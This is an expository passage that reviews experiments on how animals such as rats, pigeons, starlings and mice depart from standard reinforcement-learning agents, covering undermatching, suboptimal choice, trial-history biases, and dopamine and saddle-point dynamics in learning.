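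A standard agent would undermatch as well. Under exact matching, both sides yield the same amount of food per visit, so a Q-learner would value them equally and its softmax rule would choose each side half the time. To visit the better side more often, it must value that side more, so that side must yield more food per visit, which happens when the agent undermatches. In the rat example above, a Q-learner with a β of about 3.5 would divide its presses roughly two to one. It would fall short of the ideal observer because its choices are too noisy, which might also be why a rat falls short.

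The animals differed from standard agents in how their undermatching varied from block to block. Trepka and colleagues fitted several reinforcement-learning models to the choices and simulated the best one, in which the value of the unchosen option decays towards zero. The simulated distribution of undermatching across blocks differed from the real one by up to 9 percentage points for mice and 10 for monkeys. The largest gap fell to 6.5 points in each species when they added a memory of past choices to the monkey model and memories of both choices and losses to the mouse model. The monkeys' choice memory pushed them away from what they had just chosen, which is the opposite of perseveration. The mice's choice memory pushed them weakly towards repetition, while their loss memory encouraged them to switch after a failure.

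### Pigeons that prefer the jackpot

Undermatching animals still choose the better option more often, but the pigeons in *Maladaptive choice behaviour by pigeons* (Zentall and Stagner, 2011) preferred the worse one. The first option led on 20% of trials to a coloured light that was always followed by ten food pellets, and on the other 80% to a different light that was never followed by food. The second option always gave three pellets. The pigeons preferred the first option, although it gave two pellets on average, a third fewer than the second.

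An earlier experiment varied the chance of food instead of the amount. Pigeons chose between a 20% chance of food, with a light that immediately signaled whether food was coming, and a 50% chance, with lights that did not signal the outcome. They chose the 20% option 97% of the time. Zentall reports in *What Suboptimal Choice Tells Us About the Control of Behavior* (2019) that extensive training did not correct the preference.

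The lights are essential, although the birds cannot act on the information. Smith, Beckmann and Zentall (2017), in *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons*, offered pigeons a large uncertain reward or a smaller certain one. As losses became more likely, the birds chose the uncertain reward less often if an uninformative light followed the choice, but largely kept choosing it if a distinctive light signaled each win.

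This time a standard agent would do better than the pigeons, as would an ideal observer. A Q-learner values the jackpot option at 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 pellets and the certain option at 3. If it based the jackpot option's value on the lights that follow, the average would still be 2, because the bad light counts as well as the good one. With a softmax rule, it would sometimes choose the jackpot option, but it would choose the certain one more often.

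Positivity bias does not explain this. A Q-learner that learns more than about 1.7 times as fast from good surprises as from bad ones would value the jackpot option at more than 3 pellets, but it would do so with or without the lights. However strong, the bias would not make it prefer a 20% chance of food to a 50% chance of the same food, because it raises both values and leaves the 50% option higher.

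Zentall and colleagues mainly explain this choice by proposing that a pigeon compares the best light each option can produce and gives little weight to how often that light appears. It therefore prefers an option whose best light signals ten pellets to one whose best light signals three. *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons* (2016) supports this explanation with experiments in which making the food signal rarer hardly reduced the preference for it.

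The explanation also predicts that pigeons should be indifferent between an option that gives a food-guaranteeing light on half the trials and one that gives such a light every time, because the best lights are equally good. One experiment found indifference, but another found that pigeons came to prefer the 50% option with longer training. Zentall therefore adds *contrast*, the idea that a signal is more attractive when it exceeds the bird's expectation. The light exceeds expectation only in the 50% option, because in the other option the bird already expects food. This resembles a positive reward prediction error, but a standard agent would also subtract the equally large disappointments on the other half of the trials.

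### A hunting rule in the wrong place

Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) propose in *Irrational choice and the value of information* that the preference comes from ways of valuing prey that work in the wild. When a predator can see that its prey is certain to escape, it gives up the chase and loses no more time. A bird in the experiment has to wait ten seconds even when no food is coming, but it may value the option as though it could leave.

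Suppose a predator searches for s seconds, chases for t seconds, and catches its prey with probability p. Ignoring the time spent eating, its catch per second is p/(s + t). If it can abandon a hopeless chase immediately, it spends chase time only on successful hunts, and the rate becomes p/(s + pt). If it also ignores search time, the rate is 1/t, however small p is. Without the information that lets it abandon hopeless chases, the rate ignoring search time is only p/t. A bird that valued options in this way would prefer the informative one however rarely it gave food.

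In one experiment, six starlings chose between a 20% chance of food, with a light showing whether food would come, and a 50% chance with a light that didn't tell them. They chose the 20% option 99.9% of the time. They continued when the researchers lowered its chance of food to 10%, although this meant losing 80% of the available food. At 5% they still chose it about three-quarters of the time on average, and at zero they switched to the other option. The birds understood the lights, since when they could choose directly between them, they preferred the light for certain food to one for a 50% chance, and preferred the 50% light to the one for no food.

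Two further groups of starlings helped distinguish between the explanations. In one, the informative light appeared only at the end of the ten-second wait, when a predator would no longer have a chase to abandon. These birds chose the 50% option almost every time. In the other group, a light signalled the absence of food, but no light signalled food. These birds developed the preference more slowly but eventually chose the informative option 98% of the time. This counts against the idea that the preference depends on a conspicuous light that signals food.

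Even if the birds can abandon a ten-second chase, the 20% prey gives a higher rate of food than the 50% prey only if searching takes less than about 3.3 seconds. The starlings waited 25 seconds between trials, so the theory works only if the birds also ignore search time. Vasconcelos and colleagues state this assumption openly and justify it partly by how animals learn about signals that share a background. They also point out that wild birds usually meet prey one at a time and seldom have to choose between two.

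Results from rats are also hard for the theory to explain. In *Rats' performance in a suboptimal choice procedure implemented in a natural-foraging analogue* (González-Barriga and Orduña, 2024), rats in a maze chose a door and then ran through a tunnel that might lead to food. Given the same 20% and 50% options, six rats chose the informative 20% option only about 6% of the time. The researchers then let them leave a tunnel and start again. The rats abandoned more than 84% of the tunnels they knew to be empty and none of the others, but they still preferred the 50% option. A standard agent and a well-informed forager would both prefer that option too if starting again took long enough.

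Some earlier experiments found a pigeon-like preference in rats when levers served as signals, but several attempts to repeat this failed. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* (2023) nevertheless likens both pigeons and rats to problem gamblers. The comparison with people is doubtful too. In *Human Choice Predicted by Obtained Reinforcers, Not by Reinforcement Predictors* (2020), adults' choices depended more on the rewards they had received than on signals predicting them. The strong preference for less food is well established in pigeons and starlings, but it doesn't hold for all animals that learn from reward.

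### Are these evolved rules of thumb?

Zentall's 2019 review attributes the pigeons' preference and several other oddities to *heuristics*, simple rules that evolved because they usually work in nature. Pigeons that had gone only four hours without food preferred a pea alone to a pea with a less attractive seed, as if they were judging the average quality of the meal. After about 24 hours without food, they chose the pea with the seed. The less hungry pigeons' choice was suboptimal if measured by the amount of food, but a pigeon that isn't very hungry may not want the seed. Whether a standard agent would make the same choice depends on the reward its programmer assigns to the seed.

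The pigeons' choices in the *ephemeral reward task* are harder to explain away. Option A gives one piece of food and ends the trial. Option B immediately gives an identical piece and then lets the animal take A as well. Cleaner fish and parrots readily learned to choose B, but pigeons came to prefer A. They did worse than a Q-learner that counted only the immediate reward, which would be indifferent between the options, and worse than one that also counted later rewards, which would choose B.

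Three commentaries object to the review. Carvalho, Santos and colleagues, in *Meliorating the Suboptimal-Choice Argument*, say that Zentall does not define his heuristics clearly or show that animals use them in the wild, which leaves the heuristics as "just so stories". Vasconcelos, González and Macías, in *Evolved Psychological Mechanisms as Constraints on Optimization*, agree that the choices reflect a mismatch between the experiments and natural conditions. But they doubt that evolution supplies a special rule for each problem, because an animal with many such rules would need some way to select among them. They think it is better to look for an explanation in general learning processes.

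Pisklak, McDevitt and Dunn argue in *Clarifying Contrast, Acknowledging the Past, and Expanding the Focus* that Zentall's contrast is a new name for an explanation published in 1990, in which a light is rewarding because it signals that food is closer than the bird had reason to expect. They also object to saying that the birds fail to follow reinforcement. In behaviourist usage, if a pigeon learns to choose the 20% option over the 50% one, the 20% option is by definition more reinforcing, and the choice is suboptimal only in the amount of food it yields.

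In *The Case for a Heuristic Approach to Account for Suboptimal Choice*, Zentall accepts that the point about contrast "may be well taken" and that heuristics need clear definitions, but maintains that they lead to testable predictions. For instance, if the errors come from quick, automatic responses, a delay between the choice and its outcome should reduce them. Such a delay does help pigeons in the ephemeral reward task, which Zentall takes as a sign that they had been impulsive. But impulsiveness alone cannot explain a preference for A, because B gives the same immediate food and more later, so a bird that ignored later food would have no preference. Carvalho and colleagues suggest instead that the delay gives pigeons longer to look at B's colour, so they still remember it when the second piece of food arrives. They propose lengthening the time between the two pieces of food, which should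 make B less attractive if memory is the problem.

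## Perceptual experiments: earlier trials colour the judgment of the present one

In the experiments described so far, an animal could find the better option only by remembering the results of its earlier choices. In a perceptual task, it doesn't need to remember them. The experimenter shows the animal a stimulus, such as a striped patch on one side of a screen, and rewards it for correctly reporting where or what the stimulus is. If the experimenter picks the side at random, the last trial carries no information about the present one. An ideal observer would therefore ignore the last trial, but trained mice, rats and people are still influenced by it. Other experimenters make the sequence partly predictable to see how well animals use the pattern.

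### Two ways to shift a psychometric curve

Researchers detect these effects with a *psychometric curve*, a graph of how often the animal chooses the right-hand side at each stimulus strength, from strong on the left to strong on the right. In a trained animal the curve is S-shaped, with nearly all choices correct at the two ends and a steep climb through the middle. To look for a history effect, researchers plot separate curves for trials that followed a left choice and trials that followed a right choice. If history has no influence, the two curves coincide.

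When they differ, the form of the difference matters. Suppose one animal combines what it sees with a bias that moves the log odds by 0.5 towards the side it last chose. Another ignores the stimulus on 24% of trials and repeats its last choice. The table shows how often each would choose right.

| Stimulus | Added bias: after left / after right | Gap | Blind repetition: after left / after right | Gap |
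|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, on the left | 1% / 3% | 2 | 1% / 25% | 24 |
| Weak, on the left | 18% / 38% | 20 | 20% / 44% | 24 |
| None | 38% / 62% | 24 | 38% / 62% | 24 |
| Weak, on the right | 62% / 82% | 20 | 56% / 80% | 24 |
| Strong, on the right | 97% / 99% | 2 | 75% / 99% | 24 |

If earlier trials add a bias to an animal's judgment, its psychometric curve shifts sideways, and a strong stimulus outweighs the bias. In an animal that repeats choices regardless of the stimulus, the curve moves up or down by the same amount at every stimulus strength. The two animals can't be told apart when there is no stimulus.

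### Mice that come to expect one side

In *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 139 mice that the International Brain Laboratory had trained on a standard task. A mouse turned a wheel with its front paws to move a striped patch from the side of a screen to the centre. A correct turn earned water, and a wrong one brought a burst of noise and a pause. For the first 90 trials of a session, the patch was equally likely to appear on either side. After that, it appeared on one side 80% of the time, and the favoured side switched without warning every 20 to 100 trials.

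The contrast of the patch varied at random between 100%, 25%, 12.5%, 6.25% and zero (*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*). At zero the screen showed nothing, but one side still counted as correct, with the same 80:20 odds as the rest of the block. On those trials, a mouse could use only the history of the session to work out which side was more likely.

The mice got 58.7% of the zero-contrast trials, which had no stimulus, right. The researchers compared this with a simulated observer that knew how the blocks were generated, worked out the probability of each side from all the stimuli so far, and chose each side with that probability. It got 61.1% right. After a swap, accuracy on the zero-contrast trials dropped and then recovered. The decay constant, the time the shortfall takes to shrink to about 37% of its starting size, was 4.97 trials for the mice and 2.43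 for the observer. These recovery figures come from about 3% of the data, because few zero-contrast trials fall near a swap.

The mice performed nearly as well as the simulated observer, but that observer is itself well short of optimal. When it assigns an 80% probability to the patch being on the right, it still chooses left on a fifth of trials. Even if it always identified the current block correctly, it would be correct on only 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68% of the zero-contrast trials, while always choosing the more likely side would give 80%.

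Findling and colleagues then asked how the mice formed their expectation. They compared three families of model. One made the optimal calculation, another kept a running average of where the patch had appeared, and the third used an action kernel, which averages the mouse's own *choices*. The last of these predicted most mice best in sessions held back from the fitting:

π ← (1 − α)π + αC

Here π is the expected probability that the patch will appear on the right, and C is 1 if the mouse last chose right and 0 if it chose left. The kernel's median decay constant was 5.45 trials, which makes α about 0.18.

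A mouse doesn't need to rely on its own choices, because the feedback reveals where the patch was. If a right turn fails, the patch was on the left. Suppose a mouse starts with π at 50% and correctly chooses right five times, which raises π to 82%. It then chooses right again and is wrong. Averaging past stimuli would lower π to 67%, whereas the action kernel, which averages past choices, raises it to 85%. As the kernel predicts, the mice did worse within blocks on zero-contrast trials after an error than after a correct choice. Neither of the other two model families produces this difference. The mice also kept updating π during the first 90 trials, even though both sides were equally likely.

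This reduces their performance only slightly. In simulations, a kernel with the mice's typical decay constant came within 1.9% of the performance of the optimal calculation, and no other decay constant did much better. On most trials the mouse can see the patch and chooses correctly, so its past choices nearly match the past stimuli. The mice that Lebedeva and colleagues studied had no visible patch to guide them, so their kernel could keep them choosing the worse side until they happened to switch. Here, a clearly visible patch on the other side leads the mouse to choose that side, and that choice updates the kernel.

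### An expectation or a habit?

Findling and colleagues call π a *prior*, meaning a belief about the world that the mouse combines with what it sees. They found that the gap between the psychometric curves for the two kinds of block was widest with no stimulus and nearly vanished at full contrast. They argue that a habit of movement would have produced the same gap at every contrast.

That is true of blind repetition, as the table above shows, but not of a habit that adds to the evidence. In the model that Lebedeva and colleagues fitted, perseveration is one term in a sum of log odds, and if the sum also had a term for a visible patch, a strong patch would outweigh the perseveration. The models of Findling and colleagues have the same structure, because multiplying the prior by the likelihood of what the mouse saw amounts to adding log odds. The arithmetic is the same whether the added term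 is a belief that the patch will be on the right or an inclination to turn right. The argument therefore rules out a habit that overrides what the mouse sees, but not one that sways its choice when it is unsure. The response to errors even favours habit as the explanation, since a belief about where patches appear should weaken when a right turn fails.

Past trials can bias choices at every stimulus strength even when the animal is not following a habit that ignores the stimulus. Gupta, DePasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses*, studied 152 rats that heard clicks from both sides and had to go to the side with more. In their model, evidence accumulates from a starting point until it reaches one of two limits, and past choices and outcomes move the starting point. A small move shifts the psychometric curve sideways,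 and a large one also produces errors on easy trials, because the evidence starts so close to one limit that a little noise can carry it over. Researchers usually call such errors *lapses* and attribute them to inattention. In most of the rats, trial history changed both the position of the curve and the rate of lapses, and on average about 17% of lapses varied with trial history.

*Choice history biases evidence accumulation*, an analysis of 62 mice on the International Brain Laboratory's task, traces differences in how much the mice repeated choices to the rate at which evidence built up, not to the starting point. *Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation*, by Urai, de Gee and colleagues, had reported the same in people. In models of this kind a prior normally sets the starting point, so the result doesn't fit well with the simplest reading of π as a prior. It doesn't suggest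 that the mice repeat choices blindly either, because a mouse whose evidence builds up at a biased rate is still using the evidence.

An animal's preference for one side may also drift slowly at random. While it favours the right, its recent choices will mostly be right turns and its next one probably will be too, even if the earlier choices have no influence on it. Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*, warn that researchers who assume a stable preference can mistake such drift for an effect of history. Drift cannot explain how the mice beat chance when no stimulus was visible, because it is unrelated to the blocks. But it could explain some of the action kernel's advantage over an average of stimuli, including the poor performance after errors, because a mouse that has drifted towards the wrong side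 will tend to make repeated errors.

### History pulls in different directions

How an earlier trial biases an animal's next choice depends on whether the earlier choice was rewarded. Scott, Constantinople and colleagues (2015), in *Sources of noise during accumulation of evidence*, trained seven rats to watch flashes on their left and right and go to the side with more. Over about half a million trials, the rats favoured a side that had just rewarded them and avoided a side where they had just failed. This bias faded over three trials, and the effects of successive rewards added up. Its size did not depend on how hard the present trial was. The experimenters had chosen the correct side independently on every trial, so the bias only reduced the water the rats earned.

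*An Accumulation-of-Evidence Task Using Visual Pulses for Mice Navigating in Virtual Reality* (Pinto, Koay and colleagues, 2018) reports the opposite tendency. Mice ran on a ball through a virtual T-shaped maze, saw towers appear briefly on either side, and had to turn into the arm on the side with more towers. They tended to avoid the arm that had just rewarded them and to return to one that had not. Both effects were small, and only the tendency after errors differed significantly from zero. Pinto and colleagues point out that mice exploring a real T-maze spontaneously alternate between its arms.

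The way the experimenters ordered the trials may have contributed. To keep the two sides balanced, their program adjusted the chance of a right-hand trial. With a target of one half, it lowered that chance to 25% after a recent surplus of right-hand trials and raised it to 75% after a shortage. The correct arm would therefore have alternated somewhat more often than if a coin toss had decided each trial. In such a sequence, a mouse gets more rewards by switching arms after a reward and repeating its choice after an error, and the mice were biased in both these ways. A second adjustment, which gave a mouse more trials on the side where it made more errors, would have partly counteracted this.

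Earlier trials can also bias the same animal in opposite directions. *Opposite effects of choice history and evidence history resolve a paradox* found that people judging the direction of moving dots were biased towards their previous choice and away from the previous evidence. The bias away from the evidence grew with the strength of that evidence. Because choices mostly agree with the evidence, the two biases partly cancel, and an experiment that measures only their sum could find a net bias in either direction. *Dynamics of history-dependent perceptual judgment* found that rats were biased away from the previous stimulus, and more so when the wait between trials was longer. The rats' boundary between the two answers seemed to move gradually towards whatever they had last perceived, which made the next stimulus seem to lie further on the other side.

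The difficulty of the previous trial also affects the present choice. *Reinforcement biases subsequent perceptual decisions when confidence is low* (Lak, Hueske and colleagues, 2020) examined six datasets from mice, rats and people, covering smell, hearing and vision. In one experiment, rats sorted mixtures of two odours. After a rewarded choice on a difficult mixture, a rat was more likely to choose the same side again, but after a rewarded choice on an easy one its preference hardly changed. The previous trial had no detectable effect when the present mixture was easy. To rule out drift in side preference, the researchers measured the shift on the trials before and after each reward. A reward cannot influence an earlier choice, so they treated any shift on the trial before it as drift. The effect of difficulty remained after they subtracted this drift.

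### Learning that never stops

A reward prediction error depends on how hard the last choice was, whereas a fixed habit would not. A trained animal expects its reward on an easy trial, so it learns little from getting it. It learns more from a reward on a hard trial, which is more of a surprise.

Lak and colleagues turned this idea into a value-learning model, and Fritsche, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal regularities shape perceptual decisions and striatal dopamine signals*, started from a version of it. The learner is not certain what it saw. It has a *belief state*, here the probabilities P_L and P_R that the patch was on the left or the right. It also stores a value for each pairing of a choice with a percept. If q_RR is the value of turning right on seeing the patch on the right, and q_RL the value of turning right on seeing it on the left, then

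Q_R = P_R q_RR + P_L q_RL

δ = r − Q_R

q_RR ← q_RR + α P_R δ

q_RL ← q_RL + α P_L δ

Left turns work in the same way. This is the one-step Q-learning rule, with each update shared out according to belief.

Suppose that turning towards the perceived side has a value of 0.9, turning away from it has a value of 0.1, and the learning rate α is 0.2. On an easy trial, the learner is sure that the patch is on the right, so the expected value of turning right, Q_R, is 0.9 and a reward gives an error of only 0.1. On a hard trial, it is 60% sure, so Q_R is 0.58 and the same reward gives an error of 0.42. If the next trial shows no patch, each side has a probability of one half. Turning left is then worth 0.50, while turning right is worth 0.51 after the easy reward and 0.54 after the hard one, which makes the gap about four times as large after the hard reward. If the next patch is plainly on the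 left, neither reward makes much difference, because turning left is worth 0.9 and turning right less than 0.14.

This learner can only favour choices that were recently rewarded. Fritsche and colleagues tested whether mice are more flexible. After training ten male mice on random sequences, they gave them some days on which the patch stayed on the same side as in the previous trial 80% of the time, some on which it switched sides 80% of the time, and some on which the sequence was still random. The mice became more inclined to repeat their last successful choice in the repeating sequences and less inclined to do so in the alternating ones, and both changes improved their accuracy on the faintest patches. The adjustment took hundreds of trials spread over days, and on days with random sequences the mice still followed the pattern of the day before.

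Only the influence of the latest successful choice varied with the kind of sequence. Successful choices from two to seven trials back made mice more likely to repeat them, by about the same amount in every kind of sequence. As a result, mice in random sequences were more inclined to repeat their choice from two trials ago than their last one.

The researchers could reproduce all of this by giving the learner a memory of its last rewarded choice. The learner also stores values for each turn given that memory, learns them from the same prediction error, and adds them to the values based on sight. These extra values change slowly because the learner gives memory little weight. In an alternating sequence, they come to favour switching. In a random sequence, where any bias reduces reward, they partly cancel the influence of the latest reward. They cannot offset the influence of the reward before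 it, which the memory does not cover, so the choice from two trials back ends up with more influence. A single set of parameters fitted all three kinds of sequence, with only one more parameter than the model without memory.

Fritsche and colleagues had seen this pattern in their own mice before they built the model, but 99 other mice from the International Brain Laboratory, trained only on random sequences, showed it as well. The researchers also tested whether the eye becomes less sensitive where it has just seen a bright patch, which would discourage repeating the last choice. They showed five mice a patch in one of the four corners of the screen and had them report only left or right. Moving the patch up or down on the same side should have reduced any loss of sensitivity, but it made no difference.

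The account depends on feedback. Fritsche and colleagues note that people who get no feedback tend to repeat the choices they were *more* confident about. In *Adaptive History Biases Result from Confidence-Weighted Accumulation of past Choices*, confidence strengthened people's tendency to repeat correct choices in repetitive sequences and to switch in alternating ones.

### What is left of the departure

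The learner with a memory is still a standard agent, because the history effects it reproduces all act through reward values. The rats that favoured the rewarded side in the flash-counting task behaved roughly as such an agent would. So, perhaps, did the mice that alternated in the virtual maze, if the order of trials made alternation more rewarding. In a random sequence, the agent gets less reward than an ideal observer that knows the sequence is random. Any value learner with a constant learning rate has this failing, because it keeps updating its values even when there is nothing left to learn. Gupta and colleagues similarly describe their rats as making good decisions under a mistaken belief that the world keeps changing.

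The agent fits the mice's behaviour partly because of its input. A Q-learner given only the picture on the screen would be the version without memory, which cannot learn to alternate. The mice use different information from this version, even if they learn from that information by the same rule.

A value learner should become less inclined to repeat a choice that has just failed. The mice of Fritsche and colleagues instead tended to repeat failed choices, about as strongly seven trials later as one trial later, and the model does not reproduce this. The researchers used a statistical model to sort the trials by how engaged the mouse was. Engaged mice did switch after errors, and the repetition came from periods when a mouse largely ignored the patch and kept turning the wheel the same way. The rats in *Rats decisions flexibly integrate sensory information and recent history of outcomes* (Hyafil,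 Hermoso-Mendizabal and colleagues, 2017) responded to an error by dropping their learned tendency to repeat or alternate.

This weakens the perceptual evidence for Thorndike's law of exercise. The clearest sign that the mice in Findling and colleagues' study averaged their own past choices, regardless of outcome, was their poor performance after errors, but periods of disengagement could explain some of it. It would help to compare this account directly with a value learner that has uncertain percepts, which was not among the three families of model that Findling and colleagues tested. The comparison would have to rely largely on errors made by attentive mice, and such errors made up only 14% of the trials in Fritsche and colleagues' data.

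## Following individual mice from first session to mastery

The mice in those perceptual experiments had already learned their task, and most effects of history on their choices lasted only a few trials. A mouse takes weeks to learn such a task from scratch, and a chance event in the first few days can affect how it performs at the end. Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, followed 40 mice from their first session onwards.

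The mice turned a wheel to centre a striped patch and earn water, as in the International Brain Laboratory's task, but no blocks of trials favoured one side. On some trials the screen stayed blank, and a turn in either direction had a 50% chance of reward. Liebana and colleagues gave every mouse the full task on the first day and never changed it, whereas experimenters usually start mice on an easier version and make it harder in steps. Any change in behaviour therefore had to come from the mouse's own learning.

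Thirty of the mice reached at least 70% correct, after a median of 19 days and 3,376 trials. The other ten had not learned the task after more than 4,300 trials.

### One patch or two

For the first few days the mice ignored the patch. Their accuracy stayed at 50%, but they responded faster, which earned them more water per minute. Many also increasingly favoured one side. Then they began to respond faster when a patch was visible than when the screen was blank, although they still chose no better than chance. Their choices started to follow the patch only after that.

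Many mice used the patch on one side only. A mouse might turn right when it saw a patch on the right and turn left the rest of the time, treating a patch on the left like a blank screen. Other mice used both patches, and there was a continuous range in between. One-sided and balanced mice reached similar accuracy. Suppose a mouse notices the patch on 60% of trials. If it uses both patches, it gets those trials right and half of the others by guessing, which makes 80%. If it uses only the right patch, it gets 60% of the right-hand trials and all of the left-hand ones, which also averages 80%. The one-sided strategy is therefore as good as the balanced one, and counting rewards would not reveal which a mouse was using.

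A mouse's bias on days 4 to 8 strongly predicted its strategy in the last five days of training. Mice that had favoured right turns came to rely on the right patch and turned left whenever they didn't see it. As a result, the most one-sided mice ended up with a bias on blank trials opposite to the one they began with.

To find out where the early bias came from, Liebana and colleagues fitted a simple value learner to the first five days of choices. The learner ignored the patch and kept one value for each direction. The best account combined a fixed initial preference, such as handedness, with each mouse's history of rewards. If a mouse ignores the patch, turns in either direction are rewarded half the time, but it has to try both to find that out. If a lucky run raises the value of turning right to 0.5 while the value of turning left is still near 0, a learner using a softmax rule with a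 β of 9 will turn right 99% of the time.

None of the versions they compared had an action kernel, so, as in the reward-choice experiments, some of the apparent effect of reward could be a tendency to repeat past actions regardless of reward.

### What dopamine tracked

The release of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, often tracks the reward prediction error. Liebana and colleagues measured dopamine daily in the dorsolateral striatum, a deep region that helps animals act on what they perceive. At first, dopamine rose when water arrived but not when the patch appeared. As a mouse learned, the response to the patch grew and the response to water shrank, as expected of a prediction error once a cue comes to predict the reward.

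In one-sided mice, however, this happened for only one of the patches. A mouse that relies on the right patch but is correct equally often on both sides has as much reason to expect water after a left turn as after a right one. Yet dopamine in such a mouse hardly responded to the left patch and then rose strongly when the water came, as though the reward were unexpected. The dopamine signal apparently reflected the difference between the reward and a prediction based only on the patches the mouse was using, leaving out whatever the mouse inferred from the absence of a patch.

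In five mice, the researchers then used light to suppress dopamine release in this region throughout training. These mice stayed at about 50% correct, but they still developed side biases and became faster. Dopamine in this region seems necessary for linking a patch with a turn, but much less necessary for forming a bias.

In trained one-sided mice, the researchers did the reverse and triggered dopamine release after wrong turns. This made the mice less accurate when the patch they relied on was showing, and had no significant effect on other trials. Giving them water after wrong turns shifted their choices on every kind of trial, including blank ones, and reduced accuracy most on the side whose patch they ignored. The water reinforced the turn itself, while the dopamine changed only what the mice had learned about a patch they already used.

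### Why learning stalls

Liebana and colleagues explain these results with a small artificial network. It has one input for the left patch, one for the right patch, and a constant input that represents whatever stays the same across trials, such as the tone that starts each one. Each input passes through two layers of adjustable weights to produce a value for turning left and a value for turning right, and a softmax rule converts these values into a choice.

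The second layer makes a large difference, which is easiest to see with a single input and a reward that is always 1. Call the two weights a and b, so that the predicted reward is ab. *Gradient descent*, the usual way to train networks, moves each weight in the direction that reduces the squared prediction error:

a ← a + αb(1 − ab)

b ← b + αa(1 − ab)

Each weight's update is proportional to the other weight, so if both are zero, neither changes, even though the prediction is wrong by the whole reward. This is a *saddle point*, where the error surface is flat but falls in some directions and rises in others, like a mountain pass. Here the error falls if both weights increase together, and rises if one increases while the other becomes negative.

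A network that starts near such a point does eventually leave it, but slowly. With a learning rate of 0.01, one can compare the two-weight network with an ordinary one-weight learner:

| Predicted reward | One weight, starting at 0 | Two weights, each starting at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches 0.1 | after about 10 trials | after about 350 trials |
| Reaches 0.5 | after about 70 trials | after about 460 trials |
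| Reaches 0.9 | after about 230 trials | after about 570 trials |

The one-weight learner learns fastest at the start. The two-weight network learns almost nothing for 350 trials, then does most of its learning in the next 220. If both weights begin at 0.02, the jump comes about 70 trials earlier. When several links are growing at once, a small head start can determine which one forms first.

### How an early bias sets the route

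The full network has several saddle points, which Liebana and colleagues found by working out where the average update is zero. A simulation that happens to favour right turns early on passes close to these in order:

| Stage | Links the network has formed | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Turns at random |
| 1 | Constant input with right turns | Mostly turns right, whatever is on the screen |
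| 2 | Constant input and right patch with right turns | Still mostly turns right |
| 3 | Right patch with right turns, constant input with left turns | Turns right for the right patch and left otherwise |
| 4 | Each patch with its own turn | Uses both patches |

The network learns only about the turn it makes. Since it mostly turns right, it first learns that right turns are rewarded when the patch is on the right. Its predictions then become too high. If the constant input predicts 0.5 for a right turn and the right patch adds 0.8, the total is 1.3, but the reward is only 1. The negative error weakens the link between the constant input and right turns, so the network starts turning left when there is no patch on the right. Those left turns are often rewarded, so the constant input becomes linked with them. At stage 3 the network predicts most of its rewards without using the left patch,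 which leaves little error for learning about that patch.

An early preference for the left produces the mirror image. A simulation with no strong preference goes from a balanced version of stage 1 to stage 4. Simulations that fail to learn stay near stage 1 or 2, which may be what happened to the ten mice that never learned.

These simulations match the mice partly because the researchers fitted the average starting weights to the mice's learning curves and set the spread around those averages by hand to produce similar diversity. A version with only one adjustable layer provides better evidence for depth. It has no one-sided saddle points, and its simulations all resembled balanced mice and lacked the initial plateau.

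Depth alone was not enough to reproduce the data, though. A network with every input connected to every hidden neuron failed, but a larger network that received the pixels on the screen succeeded if its connections followed a suitable pattern. Explaining the difference between dopamine and water also required assuming that separate parts of the network learn from separate prediction errors. Even then, the simulation of triggered dopamine needed a learning rate a thousand times higher than usual after wrong turns.

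Liebana and colleagues accept that other learning rules might explain some of the results. One candidate is a rule that learns at a different rate on each side. They also suggest that the difficult starting task may have encouraged the early biases and one-sided strategies.

### A problem for value tables, but not for networks

The simplest value learner keeps a table with one entry for each combination of patch and turn. An early preference affects how soon the learner updates each entry, but has little effect on the entry's final value. With a learning rate of 0.1, fifty updates reduce the influence of the starting value to about 0.5%. After enough practice, the learner knows both patches equally well, whatever its early preference. This model therefore cannot explain why an early preference for right turns should make a mouse rely on the right patch weeks later.

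The network can reproduce the mice's learning trajectories, even though it is a standard agent with a memoryless update. The mice therefore depart from the value table, the model neuroscientists most often compare them with, but not from the networks engineers routinely train. In *Dopamine as a teaching signal*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2025) suggest that the findings could inform deep reinforcement learning in AI. For the learning trajectories, neuroscience has instead borrowed from AI, since ordinary gradient training was enough to reproduce them. The separate prediction errors are less familiar in AI.

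Plateaus followed by jumps are common in artificial networks. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) traces them to saddle points in a general class of networks, including attention-based ones. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that the randomness of ordinary training does not fundamentally change the pattern, at least in networks without nonlinear units.

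Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long the first plateau lasts. It depends on how small the starting weights are and on how many layers have such small weights. Cutting those weights from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the plateau about half again as long if two layers have small weights, and ten times as long if three do. Anything the network hasn't learned when the training budget runs out is missing from the final model. In their single-output networks, all the features grew together as the network left the first saddle point, so depth does not always make a network learn one thing at a time. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) adds that the saddle-point picture fits early learning and simple settings best, and cannot fully describe large networks.

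An animal might also move through stages because it is testing one hypothesis after another. Boyd-Meredith, Holobetz and Saxe (2025), in *Stage-like Emergence of Task Strategies in Animals and in Neural Networks*, point out that networks produce similar stages without any explicit notion of a strategy. Stages can therefore arise without hypothesis testing, though mice may still do it. Andrew Saxe also co-wrote the mouse study and the paper on network architectures, so the three papers are not independent arguments for saddle points.

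### The hot stove effect

Even a simple value learner can come to avoid an option after one bad experience. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* introduces this *hot stove effect* with the image of a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and may never go near another, even a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that the effect follows from repeating what has worked. A learner that overrates an option keeps trying it and discovers the mistake, but one that underrates an option avoids it and so doesn't find out.

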